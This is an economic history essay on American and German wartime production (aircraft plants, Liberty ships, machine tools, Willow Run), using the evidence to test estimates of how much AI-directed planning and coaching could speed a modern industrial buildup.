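Economists have long known that output per hour rises as a factory makes more of a product, but this does not prove that extra orders cause the improvement, because the government tended to give more orders to plants that were already improving. Ilzetzki tried to separate the two effects using monthly reports that aircraft makers had to file with the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and record the hours of labor in the last plane delivered each month, the floor space in use and the number of shifts. With these data he could measure total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) in planes rather than dollars.

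Ilzetzki relied on shifts in military strategy. In August 1943, for example, 60 of the 376 bombers that attacked Schweinfurt, in Germany, did not return, because the target lay beyond the range of their fighter escorts. The raid strengthened the case for building more fighters, and a shift like this raised orders for fighters whether or not a particular plant was efficient. For each production line, Ilzetzki therefore used the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or trainers, to predict demand for that line's planes. He then compared lines where predicted demand rose with lines where it did not.

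A 1 percent rise in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling orders would raise productivity by about 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). In plants that had been running their buildings for the most hours at the start of the war, the gain in output per hour was about 60 percent larger than in other plants, and the gain in total factor productivity was about twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity," the idea that a plant already at full capacity gains most from finding a better way to work.

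He found that nearly half of the plants had adopted some form of mass production by the end of the war, according to newspapers and company reports. Those that adopted it after a period of high output were mostly plants that had been near their limits. Busy plants also sent more work to small feeder shops in other towns, where they could find workers. In the median plant, the share of labor hours done outside rose from 10 to 30 percent. After orders rose, absence and quitting grew less in plants with long workweeks than in the others, perhaps because managers there had already been forced to deal with the problem. A North American Aviation plant in Kansas City, for example, cut absence from 8.2 percent of hours to 3.2 percent by offering prizes for good attendance and reducing the workweek from six ten-hour days to five.

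The main result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Ilzetzki (2021), in *Learning by Necessity*, an early set of slides, put the effect at 0.2 percent rather than a third of a percent. The extra gain in busy plants is even less certain, because the strategic shifts predicted demand only weakly once Ilzetzki allowed for the plants' age. A standard measure of the shifts' strength fell to 3, when economists usually want at least 10. Some of the estimated side effects also look too large, such as a 1 percent rise in demand leading busy plants to outsource another 10 percentage points of their work. Because he compares plants with each other, his method cannot explain gains they all shared.

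Aircraft makers knew how car factories worked, but they thought such methods would cost too much for the few planes they sold in peacetime. AI would not have modernized these plants in 1938, because they lacked orders. Once the orders came, the hard part was organizing the change. Some executives thought feeder shops were more trouble than they were worth, because someone had to inspect their parts and keep up with design changes. AI could do much of that checking and scheduling.

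### Testing the tenfold estimate

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI directing human workers, without any new robots, could raise physical output about tenfold. AI coaching would double output by bringing the average worker close to the best, and better planning would triple it by bringing the average firm close to the best. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken would move to manual work, doubling output again. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note and says it is uncertain about all three figures.

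The first figure rests on the range of pay among American laborers, from $13 to $26 an hour, and on studies finding that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The wartime evidence partly supports it. Incentive pay raised output per hour by about 1.4 times, and Boeing got far more output from less skilled workers. But Boeing's gain came mostly from organizing the work better, which Forethought counts under firms. On an assembly line, one fast worker adds little output unless he is at the slowest station.

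The figure for firms is the largest, and it overlaps with the first because a top firm produces three times the average partly by employing better workers and owning better machines. Multiplying the two gains therefore counts some of the same advantage twice. The wartime aircraft industry offers a rough check on the combined gain. Between 1942 and 1945, hours worked and floor space grew about 2.5 times while the number of planes grew 3.5 times, so each unit of input produced about 1.4 times as many planes. The planes were also getting bigger, and Ilzetzki puts the gain measured by weight at roughly 250 percent, a factor of 3.5. Better workers, better management, practice and new equipment together thus multiplied productivity by between 1.4 and 3.5, compared with 6 for Forethought's first two factors. The industry was moving from handwork to mass production, so it had unusual room to improve.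 Many factories today already use line methods, though AI may find improvements that wartime managers missed.

Forethought's weakest figure is the doubling of manual workers, for which it gives no evidence beyond saying that the gain "could easily be" that large. In the United States, the number of people in manufacturing, mining and construction rose by only 19 percent between 1941 and 1943, and then fell. One favored industry could grow much faster by drawing workers from the others, but the economy as a whole could not. Employment outside farming, transport and industry, which includes most office and shop work, rose by 0.9 million between 1941 and 1944 because the country still needed that work. AI could remove the need for people to do it, so the 1940s do not show how many would then be available for manual jobs. The foundries do show that people may refuse hot, dirty jobs even when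 their country is at war.

More workers also need machines and buildings to work with. If capital accounts for a third of production, as Ilzetzki assumes, and the number of machines and buildings stays the same, doubling the workers multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. Extra shifts could bring the gain closer to 2, since factories usually stand idle for much of the day. Even at the end of 1942, the median aircraft plant was producing only 52 percent of what it could have with full shifts around the clock.

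| Source of gain | Forethought's multiplier | More cautious range |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers and better-run firms | 6 | 1.4 to 3.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Total | 12, rounded to 10 | about 1.5 to 5.5 |

The lower range assumes that AI achieves no more than the aircraft industry did in the war, and that few office workers move to factories. The upper range assumes that the whole economy matches the best wartime gain and that the number of manual workers doubles. Both assume that metal and other supplies keep up. The aircraft industry took about three years to make its gains. Similar gains might come sooner with AI, but workers would still need time to move, train and rearrange their factories.

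### What AI could do without robots

AI would help most with the shortage of skills. It could design jigs, turn blueprints into pictures and explain tasks to new workers. This instruction matters more when a plant replaces most of its staff every year. AI could not give a welder a steady hand, but it could point out mistakes and shorten the practice needed. It could also take over much of the supervisors' work. Boeing had to promote some of its best craftsmen to oversee beginners, and with AI supervisors more of them could have kept doing skilled work.

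AI could also help match work to the available workers. Until November 1944, foundries had no reliable way to tell which castings were for which weapon, so scarce molders sometimes made parts for less urgent programs. AI could trace each casting to its weapon, find towns with spare workers, and divide a job among dozens of small shops there.

In a country where almost everyone already has a job, AI could add workers only by taking over some jobs and freeing the people who did them. It also could not house workers. When Bell Aircraft opened a bomber plant in Marietta, Georgia, it had to build hundreds of houses and run buses from as far as 60 miles away, and it opened day care centers so that mothers could work. AI could plan the houses and bus routes, but people would still have to build the houses, drive the buses and care for the children. AI might also notice fatigue early and arrange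 better shifts, but workers would still produce less per hour in a ten-hour day than in an eight-hour one.

Workers would also have to accept being monitored. Forethought imagines them wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and correct their work. Some might welcome the help, but others might quit or strike. In 1943, 5 percent of American factory workers quit every month. In 1944, about 2.1 million workers took part in nearly 5,000 strikes, although unions had promised not to strike during the war. A government could compel people to work, as Britain and the Soviet Union did, but the US Congress refused to do so even during World War II.

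## How much did practice and design changes matter?

Factories usually need less labor per unit as they make more units. The first Liberty cargo ship from the California Shipbuilding (Calship) yard in Los Angeles took 1.73 million hours of work. The last one, delivered in May 1944, took 475,000. Economists have often credited such gains to practice. If they are right, AI might do some of the practicing in simulation before a factory opens. If the gains came mostly from bigger workshops and better cranes, simulation would save much less.

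### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a particular airplane in a particular plant falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. This pattern is called the learning curve:

c(n) = c(1) × n^(-b)

Here c(n) is the labor hours, or the cost, of the nth unit, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. According to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), Wright later headed American aircraft production during the war, and the government often used his rule when negotiating prices with manufacturers.

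Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts hours per unit by 20 percent. Then 2^(-b) = 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth about 51,000 and the thousandth about 11,000. More than half of that drop occurs by the eighth unit. Each doubling requires more units than the last, so a factory that has made 1,000 units must make another 1,000 to cut hours per unit by a further 20 percent.

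The formula describes the fall in costs without explaining it. Workers may be getting quicker, but costs would fall in much the same way if managers were buying better machines or cutting corners.

### What made Liberty ships cheaper?

Liberty ships became the standard example of the learning curve because 16 American yards built 2,580 of them to one design. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives these figures for four of the largest yards:

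| Yard | Labor hours, first ship | Labor hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

The Richmond yard once built a ship in 7 days, but that was a publicity stunt, and its next fastest took 25.

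A yard could launch ships only as fast as it could clear its ways, the berths where crews assembled hulls. Most yards therefore built large sections of each ship inland and lifted them onto the ways with cranes. This freed the ways sooner and saved labor, because welders could turn a section to a convenient angle or use automatic machines.

In 1945 Allan Searle, a government statistician, found that labor hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of a yard's output. A comparison of only Calship's first and last ships gives a drop of about 14 percent per doubling. Twenty years later the economist Leonard Rapping used data from 15 yards to test whether factors other than practice could explain the gain. After controlling for labor, the number of shipways and calendar time, he still found that each doubling of a yard's past output was associated with 11 to 34 percent more production.

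Rapping used the number of ways to measure all of a yard's equipment because he had no better data. Thompson found the missing records in the National Archives. Calship got its 14 ways at the start for $9.1 million, only a third of what the government authorized for the yard. The rest went to things like bigger cranes, more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding equipment, much of it after the yard had laid its first 19 keels. Equipment and past output grew together so closely that a statistical test could easily attribute the effect of one to the other. When Thompson replaced past output with equipment in Rapping's formula, the result hardly changed.

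The new equipment may itself have been a product of practice, because managers learned what they needed by building ships. Admiral Howard Vickery of the Maritime Commission told Congress that yards kept thinking of new things they wanted. Thompson answers that the big investments closely followed new orders, after Pearl Harbor and then after heavy losses to submarines in the spring of 1942. This explains the timing of the investments, but experience could still have influenced what the yards bought.

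Thompson attributes the whole 45 percent fall in hours over the first twenty ships to the yard's completion, because crews built the early ships while it was unfinished. He attributes most of the later fall to new equipment. On average, that leaves only about 5 percent of the reduction for all other causes, including practice.

This result depends heavily on his assumptions. A simple learning curve drawn through Calship's first and last ships predicts that hours per ship would fall 49 percent over the first twenty, so practice fits those ships about as well as the unfinished yard does. Thompson also used the number of ships already built to correct for errors in his equipment data. That works only if building earlier ships did not directly reduce hours, which is the point in dispute. If practice did help, his method would credit much of its effect to equipment. His estimate of equipment's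 effect does look too large. It implies that doubling a yard's equipment cut hours per ship by about two thirds, while the one-third capital share that Ilzetzki assumed for aircraft plants would imply a cut of about a fifth.

The journal version, Thompson (2001), also titled *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, makes weaker claims. It finds that including the equipment data changes the estimated rate of learning, and that some of the measured gain came from lowering quality.

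### The cost of speed

On January 16, 1943, the tanker Schenectady split in two in calm water beside a dock in Oregon, a day after its completion. Other welded ships cracked that winter, some of them at sea. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships built at Calship, 63 eventually fractured, 19 of them seriously enough to endanger the ship.

Some welders, who earned bonuses for fast work, had filled joints with loose metal and put a thin weld over the top. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had also told yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than making them fully durable.

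Thompson tested whether ships built with less labor cracked more often, allowing for how long each ship served. The predicted chance of a fracture was close to zero for ships built with 1.25 million direct labor hours and almost a third for ships built with 350,000. Design changes that the authorities required in the spring of 1943 cut the risk for the fastest-built ships to about a tenth. Even with generous allowances for repairs and lost service, Thompson found that fractures offset only a small part of the labor saved, so most of the saving did not come from lower quality.

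### Learning without new equipment

A modern car factory offers a cleaner test, because its equipment barely changed and so cannot explain its improvement. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one year, just after the company had redesigned the car and reorganized the line. The plant recorded several hundred operations on each car. In mid-August there were about 70 defects per car, and over the next eight weeks that number fell by more than 80 percent.

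The workers' skill does not seem to explain much of it either. A second shift began seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent only a week watching the line, yet their defect rate was lower than the first shift's almost from the beginning. Defect rates were only slightly higher on days when many workers were absent. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organization, for example in an adjusted tool or a corrected procedure that a newcomer could use straight away.

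Later evidence on shipyards fits this. Earlier researchers thought that yards lost much of what they learned, perhaps because so many workers quit. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much less forgetting, and possibly none. This is encouraging for AI, since software can copy a corrected procedure to another factory more easily than it can copy a welder's experience.

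### Practice or the passage of time?

Costs can also fall because the whole economy gets better at making things. In peacetime this is hard to separate from practice, because output usually grows steadily and both effects then appear as a smooth decline in costs. Lower costs can also raise output, because a cheaper product attracts more buyers.

The war made the two easier to tell apart because orders depended mostly on what the armed forces needed, and they rose and fell sharply. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943, dropped steeply by the following spring and never got back to its peak, but labor hours per car kept falling.

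Lafond and colleagues assembled 152 monthly records of labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and ten indexes of contract prices. They fitted a learning curve with an extra term for time:

c(t) = c(0) × Z(t)^(-b) × e^(-at)

Z is the total number made so far, and a is the rate at which costs would fall even if the factory made nothing. An earlier version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* attributed roughly half of the decline in costs to experience and half to time. The published version (2022) reports about the same split.

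Behind this average, experience cut costs sharply for some products and hardly at all for others. The data also cannot show why experience mattered. Lafond and colleagues assume that labor and equipment grow in step, which they admit may be wrong for the war. Some of the savings they attribute to experience could therefore have come from new machines, as at Calship. Their study is still the broadest evidence available, and given its results, practice very probably had some effect.

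The split between experience and time matters for a fast buildup. Suppose a factory's unit cost halves over two years, during which it makes 16 times as many units as it had made before. If experience and time contributed equally, each multiplied the cost by about 0.71. If the factory made the same number of units in six months, it would get the full benefit of experience but only a quarter of the time. Time would then multiply the cost by about 0.92, and the unit cost would fall to 65 percent of its starting level. To reach 50 percent, AI would also have to speed up whatever was improving with time, such as the quality of parts from suppliers.

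### Germany's "armament miracle"

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. By July 1944 the official index of German arms output had more than tripled, and historians often credited his reforms. Speer cut the number of weapon types and small design changes, made firms share their methods, and replaced contracts that covered all of a firm's costs with fixed-price contracts, so that firms could gain by becoming more efficient.

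Scherner and Streb's draft paper *Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German “armament miracle”?* checks this account against annual audits of six aircraft manufacturers. Most of the reforms had reached these firms before Speer became involved in aircraft production. Fixed prices began in 1937, and in 1938 the government told aircraft makers to concentrate on a few types. Junkers, which designed the Ju 88 bomber, was already helping other firms build it.

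The index also overstated growth under Speer. His staff measured growth from January and February 1942, when output was low, so the index left out the large rise between 1938 and 1940. Later figures probably included repaired planes and weapons from occupied countries.

Scherner and Streb find steady growth rather than a sudden jump, and they attribute it to practice and to more equipment and labor. At most of the six firms, both fixed assets and the workforce grew by more than 10 percent a year. Many of the added workers were forced laborers. By March 1944, more than half of the manual workers at Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg were concentration camp prisoners.

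Their case resembles the one against the Controlled Materials Plan, which also began after much of the growth credited to it. But most of the audits stop in 1943, a year before production peaked, and Scherner and Streb say that aircraft firms may not be typical of German arms makers. Like Thompson, they also have difficulty separating the effects of practice and equipment, because the two grew together.

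### How productivity fell while production lines improved

Although many production lines improved with practice, American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient, according to Field (2023) in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about a tenth in all, after growing by about 3 percent a year over the previous twelve years.

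Both findings can be true, because a factory loses much of what it has learned when it changes products. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s more cheaply each month, then stops, installs new tools and starts building the B-29, a larger and more advanced bomber. The B-29 costs much more to build at first, but its cost also falls month by month. Productivity could still be lower at the end than at the start, even though costs fell at all times except during the changeover.

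Switching products can erase much of what a plant has gained from practice. On a 20 percent learning curve, each doubling of cumulative output cuts labor per unit by 20 percent, so a plant that needs 100,000 hours for its first unit needs about 11,000 for its thousandth. If it then switches to an equally difficult product and none of its experience carries over, it starts again at 100,000 hours. By the hundredth unit, labor has fallen 77 percent to about 23,000 hours, but that is still twice what the plant needed per unit before the switch. In 1942 thousands of factories were going through some version of this at once.

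The switch also reduces output while the tools are changing. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff 2025) repeats Field's example of Ford's move from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Sales of the new model passed a million by February 1929.

Besides changeovers, Field blames shortages, hoarding and production lines that kept stopping, so his 3.7 percent does not measure lost practice alone. The figure is also uncertain because it depends on how much of the rise in munitions prices was inflation. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth less than three B-24s, some of the extra cost was inflation, which makes productivity look worse. No market existed to establish what a B-29 was worth, and officials in 1943 assumed that munitions prices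 were flat. Field's estimate for 1941 to 1948, a fall of 1.4 percent a year, is safer because it compares two years of mostly civilian production. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's case.

Field's argument matters for AI because a new buildup would probably switch many factories to unfamiliar products. Faster learning would then be most valuable in the first months after each switch, when costs are furthest above their old level.

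### Freezing a design or changing it

A factory learns fastest when it makes the same weapon repeatedly, but soldiers and pilots keep finding faults in the design. Officials can freeze the design and get large numbers of weapons with known faults, or accept every change, which repeatedly stops the line and makes workers relearn their jobs.

Levitt and colleagues measured part of this effect. The car plant they studied added a second version of the car 17 weeks after the first, and a third version 13 weeks later. Although the versions shared a similar frame and engine, each new one began with far more defects than the cars already in production, and it also increased errors on those cars.

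The Army Air Forces used two methods to limit the disruption from design changes. Under block production, a manufacturer built a batch of identical planes and saved most changes for the start of the next batch. The Army Air Forces also sent finished planes to modification centers, where mechanics added new equipment or adapted a plane for a particular climate or mission. The assembly line could keep moving, but mechanics still had to do the extra work, often by cutting into newly finished planes.

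If a changeover stops a line for two days, starting a new block every 30 working days reduces output by about 6 percent, and an improvement waits about 15 days on average to reach the line. Starting one every 120 days reduces output by less than 2 percent, but the average wait is 60 days. In a simple model where the loss from waiting rises steadily with time, the best interval varies with the square root of the output lost per changeover. If AI cut that lost output to a quarter by preparing drawings, orders and instructions in advance, blocks could be half as long. Removing and installing heavy tools would still take time, so the saving would be smaller where tooling causes most of the delay.

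The B-29 went into production before its design was ready. The Army ordered hundreds before the first prototype flew in September 1942. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down a prototype and killed its crew. Factories went on building planes while engineers were still changing the design. Many of the early deliveries could not go to war, so counts of planes leaving the factory overstated how many the Army could use. In March and April 1944, mechanics and factory workers in Kansas, many working outdoors in the cold, rushed to make about 150 of them ready for combat.

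Starting before the design was finished may still have saved time, because waiting would have delayed the factories. AI might have found conflicts between parts earlier and kept track of which changes each plane had received. AI could not have shown that an engine was safe without running it, often for many hours and at full power in the air.

### Starting further down the curve

Much of the learning in a new factory concerns the order of tasks, the fit of parts and the balance of work between stations. Engineers can test a good deal of this on a computer before building the first unit, and AI could test far more arrangements than people have time for. In the car plant, a fifth of the assembly stations produced over 80 percent of the defects, and the same stations tended to cause trouble on both shifts. If AI could identify even half of those stations in advance, engineers could fix them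 before production began.

The value of such a head start depends on how many units the factory will make. The table again uses the 20 percent curve and a first unit that takes 100,000 hours, and it assumes that simulation is worth as much as building some real units.

| Head start from simulation | Hours for the first real unit | Labor saved over 100 units | Labor saved over 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
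| Starts at the 8th unit | 51,000 | 10% | 3% |
| Starts at the 100th unit | 23,000 | 38% | 14% |

A head start helps most with products a country makes in small numbers, such as submarines, because a factory making thousands of units, as with missiles, would soon learn the same lessons anyway. The first row seems plausible for a product similar to existing ones. The second row is optimistic for a new weapon, because it assumes that simulation can replace 99 real units.

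AI could also pool what different factories learn. If ten plants each build 100 units and share nothing, each needs about 23,000 hours for its last unit. If every plant learned immediately from all 1,000 units, it would need about 11,000. Real factories fall in between. Researchers disagree about how much wartime shipyards gained from each other's experience, and some find only small effects. Yards differed in layout and equipment, so a fix that worked in Oregon might not have worked in Baltimore. AI could copy lessons faster and adapt them to each plant, and the gain would be largest if the plants were built alike.

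Simulation is weakest where nobody yet understands the physics. After the Schenectady broke, investigators funded more than thirty research projects on welded ships, and for some time they could only guess at the cause. A computer model built on the steel and welding data of 1942 would have had the same gaps. Engineers now know far more about steel, but there can be similar gaps in their knowledge of a new alloy, battery or sensor, which they fill by making samples and testing them until they break.

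Small faults in real parts are also hard to predict. The car plant built a few dozen prototypes a week before full production to find major problems and train its workers, but it still started full production with about 70 defects per car. AI could read the data from each tool as the cars came down the line and suggest fixes within hours, which might shorten the eight weeks it took to remove most of the defects. It would need some cars to learn from, and the first ones would still have faults.

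## How long did it take to build plants and machine tools?

In 1941 much of American industry was still waiting for factory buildings and tools. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized after June 1940 had finished a plane by Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943. Most of the planes America made in 1942 came from older plants that their owners had enlarged.

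Other weapons came faster. Hacker (2025) finds in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of wartime munitions production, that most of the plants built specially for munitions were running before America entered the war. Even so, the whole mobilization took several years, not the 18 months that prewar planners had expected. If time-to-build explains the slow start, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect, the value of AI depends on how much of that time went into thinking rather than digging, cutting metal and testing.

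### From machine tool to weapon

According to TIME's 1942 article *Tooling up for 44-54?*, most of the weapons then in use had left the factory six months earlier. The factories had opened in 1941 with machine tools ordered late in 1940. Getting more tanks to an army by the spring of 1942 therefore required ordering lathes about a year and a half before. TIME expected tools made during 1942 to produce weapons that would reach the front in late 1943 or 1944.

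Because of the lag between making tools and making weapons with them, toolmaking peaked well before weapons output. The trade magazine American Machinist puts the toolmaking peak in 1942. Its *Machining for freedom* dates the last big government order for aviation tools to that November, a year before the general peak in munitions. A rival who counted only finished weapons in 1941 would have missed most of the buildup, but machine tool orders would have given more than a year's warning.

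The United States also had a head start because Britain and France had ordered thousands of American planes and engines. By February 1941 they had committed about $123 million to expanding plants and speeding up production. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* estimates that the foreign orders brought forward the peak in aircraft output by as much as a year.

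### The shortage of machine tools

TIME's *Bottlenecks*, from the autumn of 1939, described toolmaking as artisan-like work and reported that some special tools took up to two years. TIME counted some 800 toolmaking firms, nearly all small and family-owned, which together made $100 to $150 million worth of tools in a normal year. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study of the car industry's conversion to war work, reports that about 200 small businesses made most of the tools used in industry. Customers could not fall back on modern equipment of their own, since two thirds of the tools in use at 251 surveyed companies dated from before 1928.

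As orders arrived, delivery times for machine tools stretched to between 6 and 12 months. By the end of 1940 the industry had a backlog equal to about a year of work at full capacity, according to TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Britain took about a fifth of that year's output. The Army Air Corps wanted to stop exports of tools that aircraft makers could use, but Britain needed them too urgently.

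Contemporary figures for output differ, partly because some are forecasts made before the year was over:

| Year | Machine-tool output, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 |
| 1940 | "over 400" or 450 |
| 1941 | 775 or 840 (early forecast: 650) |
| 1942 | 1,500 forecast; the government asked for about 2,000 |

Machine tool output roughly doubled each year between 1939 and 1941. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that deliveries rose from $200 million to $840 million over that period, while the industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000. Deliveries per worker therefore rose by about 64 percent in dollar terms, though longer hours, subcontracting and higher prices probably account for much of that.

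Machine tool output might have grown faster if toolmakers had wanted to expand. A machine tool can last for decades, so a wartime boom reduces later sales. TIME noted that the industry would make ten normal years' worth of tools in 1942 and might then have little to do until 1954. In 1940 most firms resisted pressure to expand and preferred to ration tools among their customers. They also hesitated to build tools before a customer had signed, because the customer might cancel.

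The government removed some of this risk by becoming the customer. The Defense Plant Corporation, a public body set up in August 1940 to finance war factories, bought tools for a shared pool and assigned them to contractors. It made its first large purchase, worth $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders reached $1.36 billion in 1942. Buying earlier would have let toolmakers start expanding earlier. Their output was doubling every year, so if that growth rate had stayed the same, starting six months sooner would have meant about 40 percent more tools at any later date.

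Bad planning caused some of the shortage. Mason Britton, a magazine publisher who worked out priorities for machine tools, found that officials wanted new plants but did not realize that the buildings would be useless without tools. Contractors usually ordered tools only after signing the main contract for a weapon, so many orders went out when the factory already needed the tools. Some firms kept idle tools that other plants were waiting for. AI could have listed the tools each weapon needed before anyone signed a contract, and searched company records for idle machines.

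The effect on weapons is harder to measure. According to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the air forces history, almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed machine tools for its delays at some point between 1940 and 1943, but manufacturers had a reason to blame their suppliers. Some cases are clear, such as the Martin bomber plant at Omaha, which should have had all its tools by January 1, 1942, but had half of them. By the end of that year aircraft makers had most of the tools they needed, and by mid-1943 the country had a substantial surplus.

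### Why toolmakers grow slowly at first

Machine tool makers need machine tools for their own production, so to expand they must keep some of their output, which temporarily leaves less for their customers.

Suppose toolmakers own 100 machine tools, and each tool can make 2 more in a year. If the toolmakers sell all the new tools, customers get 200 every year. If they keep a quarter of the first year's output, customers get 150 that year, but the toolmakers then own 150 tools and make 300 in the second year.

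| Year | Delivered in total, keeping none | Delivered in total, keeping a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 375 |
| 3 | 600 | about 710 |

Expanding the toolmakers' capacity helps customers who can wait three years but hurts those who need tools within two. A country that expects war next spring may sensibly choose slower growth. Better calculation would help officials choose what share of tools to keep for expansion, but it would not remove this trade-off.

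Aircraft makers faced the same choice. William Knudsen, the former General Motors president then directing defense production, said plane exports had dropped because manufacturers had to concentrate on future capacity and temporarily neglect current output, TIME reported.

Toolmakers also increased output by running their existing tools for more hours. In 1940 their sales more than doubled while their floor space grew by only 30 percent. Longer hours give a quick gain, but only once, because a shop that already runs day and night must wait for new tools and machinists to grow further. An AI-run buildup might get a similar early boost by using idle shifts and then slow down.

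### Who would pay for the plants

In the summer of 1940 the Army had money for planes but could not persuade manufacturers to sell them. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress had cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost at the end of June, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that the emergency would end and leave them with expensive factories that tax law let them write off only over 16 to 20 years.

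In early October, Congress replaced the fixed limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off new plants over five years. The Army had already saved some time in mid-August by letting manufacturers buy tools and materials before they had contracts. This mattered because the tools and equipment were expected to cost more than the new buildings.

Many companies and banks still would not take the risk, so the government usually built the plant and leased it to a manufacturer. It paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. The larger aircraft makers also hesitated because they worried that government factories would create new competitors, and they had opposed trial orders for car firms.

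The government was slow to decide too. After war began in Europe in 1939, General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, proposed 20 government factories that could each build 1,200 planes a year, for a total of $140 million. The government mostly ignored the proposal. In September 1940 Arnold asked for new bomber plants. President Roosevelt approved two in November, the number rose to four after further study, and the government signed the construction contracts in February and March 1941. About six months passed between Arnold's request and the start of any work, or well over a year counting from his first proposal.

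AI could have worked out within days that four plants were needed, and it could have drafted the contracts and shown each side what a profit limit would cost. But the manufacturers already understood the main problem, which was that they could lose a great deal of money if the war ended early, and only Congress could change that.

### Willow Run

Willow Run was the best-known of the new aircraft factories. Ford began building it in 1941 to make B-24 bombers. Most of the dates below come from *Chronology*, a list of events at the plant. The date the last concrete was poured comes from the Ann Arbor District Library, and the monthly output figures come from Sherman, a local writer.

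| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 21, 1941 | The Army sends Ford letters of intent for B-24 production |
| April 18, 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
| December 4, 1941 | Builders pour the last concrete for the airfield |
| June 1942 | The plant employs 22,435 people |
| September 10, 1942 | Ford finishes the first B-24 |
| January 1943 | 31 planes in the month |
| June 1943 | 190 planes in the month; employment peaks at 42,506 |
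| August 11, 1943 | The Army Air Forces confronts Ford over repeatedly missed schedules |
| March 1944 | Production peaks at one plane every 63 minutes |
| June 28, 1945 | Production ends with the 8,685th plane |

The first plane came 17 months after groundbreaking, and output peaked 18 months after that. Some local accounts put the first plane in the summer of 1942. Ford originally agreed to make 100 sets of B-24 parts a month for other companies to assemble. Later in 1941 the government roughly tripled the planned size, to 150 sets and 200 complete bombers a month.

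Construction probably did not determine when the first plane appeared. The airfield was ready nine months before the plane, and more than 22,000 people already worked at the plant by June 1942.

Tooling took longer. A B-24 had about 1.2 million parts, and Ford needed more than 30,000 metal dies to stamp them, as many as it would need for eight or nine car model changes. Nine hundred people designed the critical tooling, day and night, seven days a week. Engineers produced five miles of blueprints a day for four months, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*. Ford set up a full assembly line from the beginning, which made the tooling job bigger, and it started production later than most other airframe makers. But the tooling included some very fast machines. One fixture for the center wing did in hours a job that took Consolidated, the company that designed the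 B-24, 19 days and 10,000 hours of labor.

Design changes slowed tooling further. The Army released eight changes between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was trying to plan the parts and the building. Wanek counts 372 modifications to the initial design, which took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Changes to the nose turret in 1943 took another 53,000 hours of engineering and 208,000 of retooling. Engineering was 14 percent of the labor in the earlier changes and 20 percent in the turret change, so an AI that did all the engineering would have left at least 80 percent of the labor to toolmakers.

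How long a job takes depends on the number of workers and the order of the tasks, as well as the hours of labor. If 900 designers worked 48 hours a week, they could finish 48,000 hours of engineering in a little over a week. At the same weekly hours, 1,000 toolmakers would need six weeks for 290,000 hours of retooling. Engineering could still delay the whole job, because toolmakers cannot cut a die until they have its drawing.

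Labor and housing problems slowed the ramp-up more than they slowed the first plane. Almost everyone, including Ford and the federal government, assumed workers would commute. By August 1942 some were camping near the plant in crowded, dirty conditions, and the state police evicted them. The government had announced plans for a permanent town of 6,000 homes that May. Officials cut it to 2,500 homes in August and switched to temporary housing in October, at the request of the car workers' union. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments that August, two months after employment peaked.

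AI planners could easily have forecast the need for housing in early 1941, when Ford knew roughly how many people it would hire. Construction of the dormitories could then have started a year earlier. AI planners might not have shortened the argument over whether the town should be permanent, because it was about what people wanted the area to become after the war.

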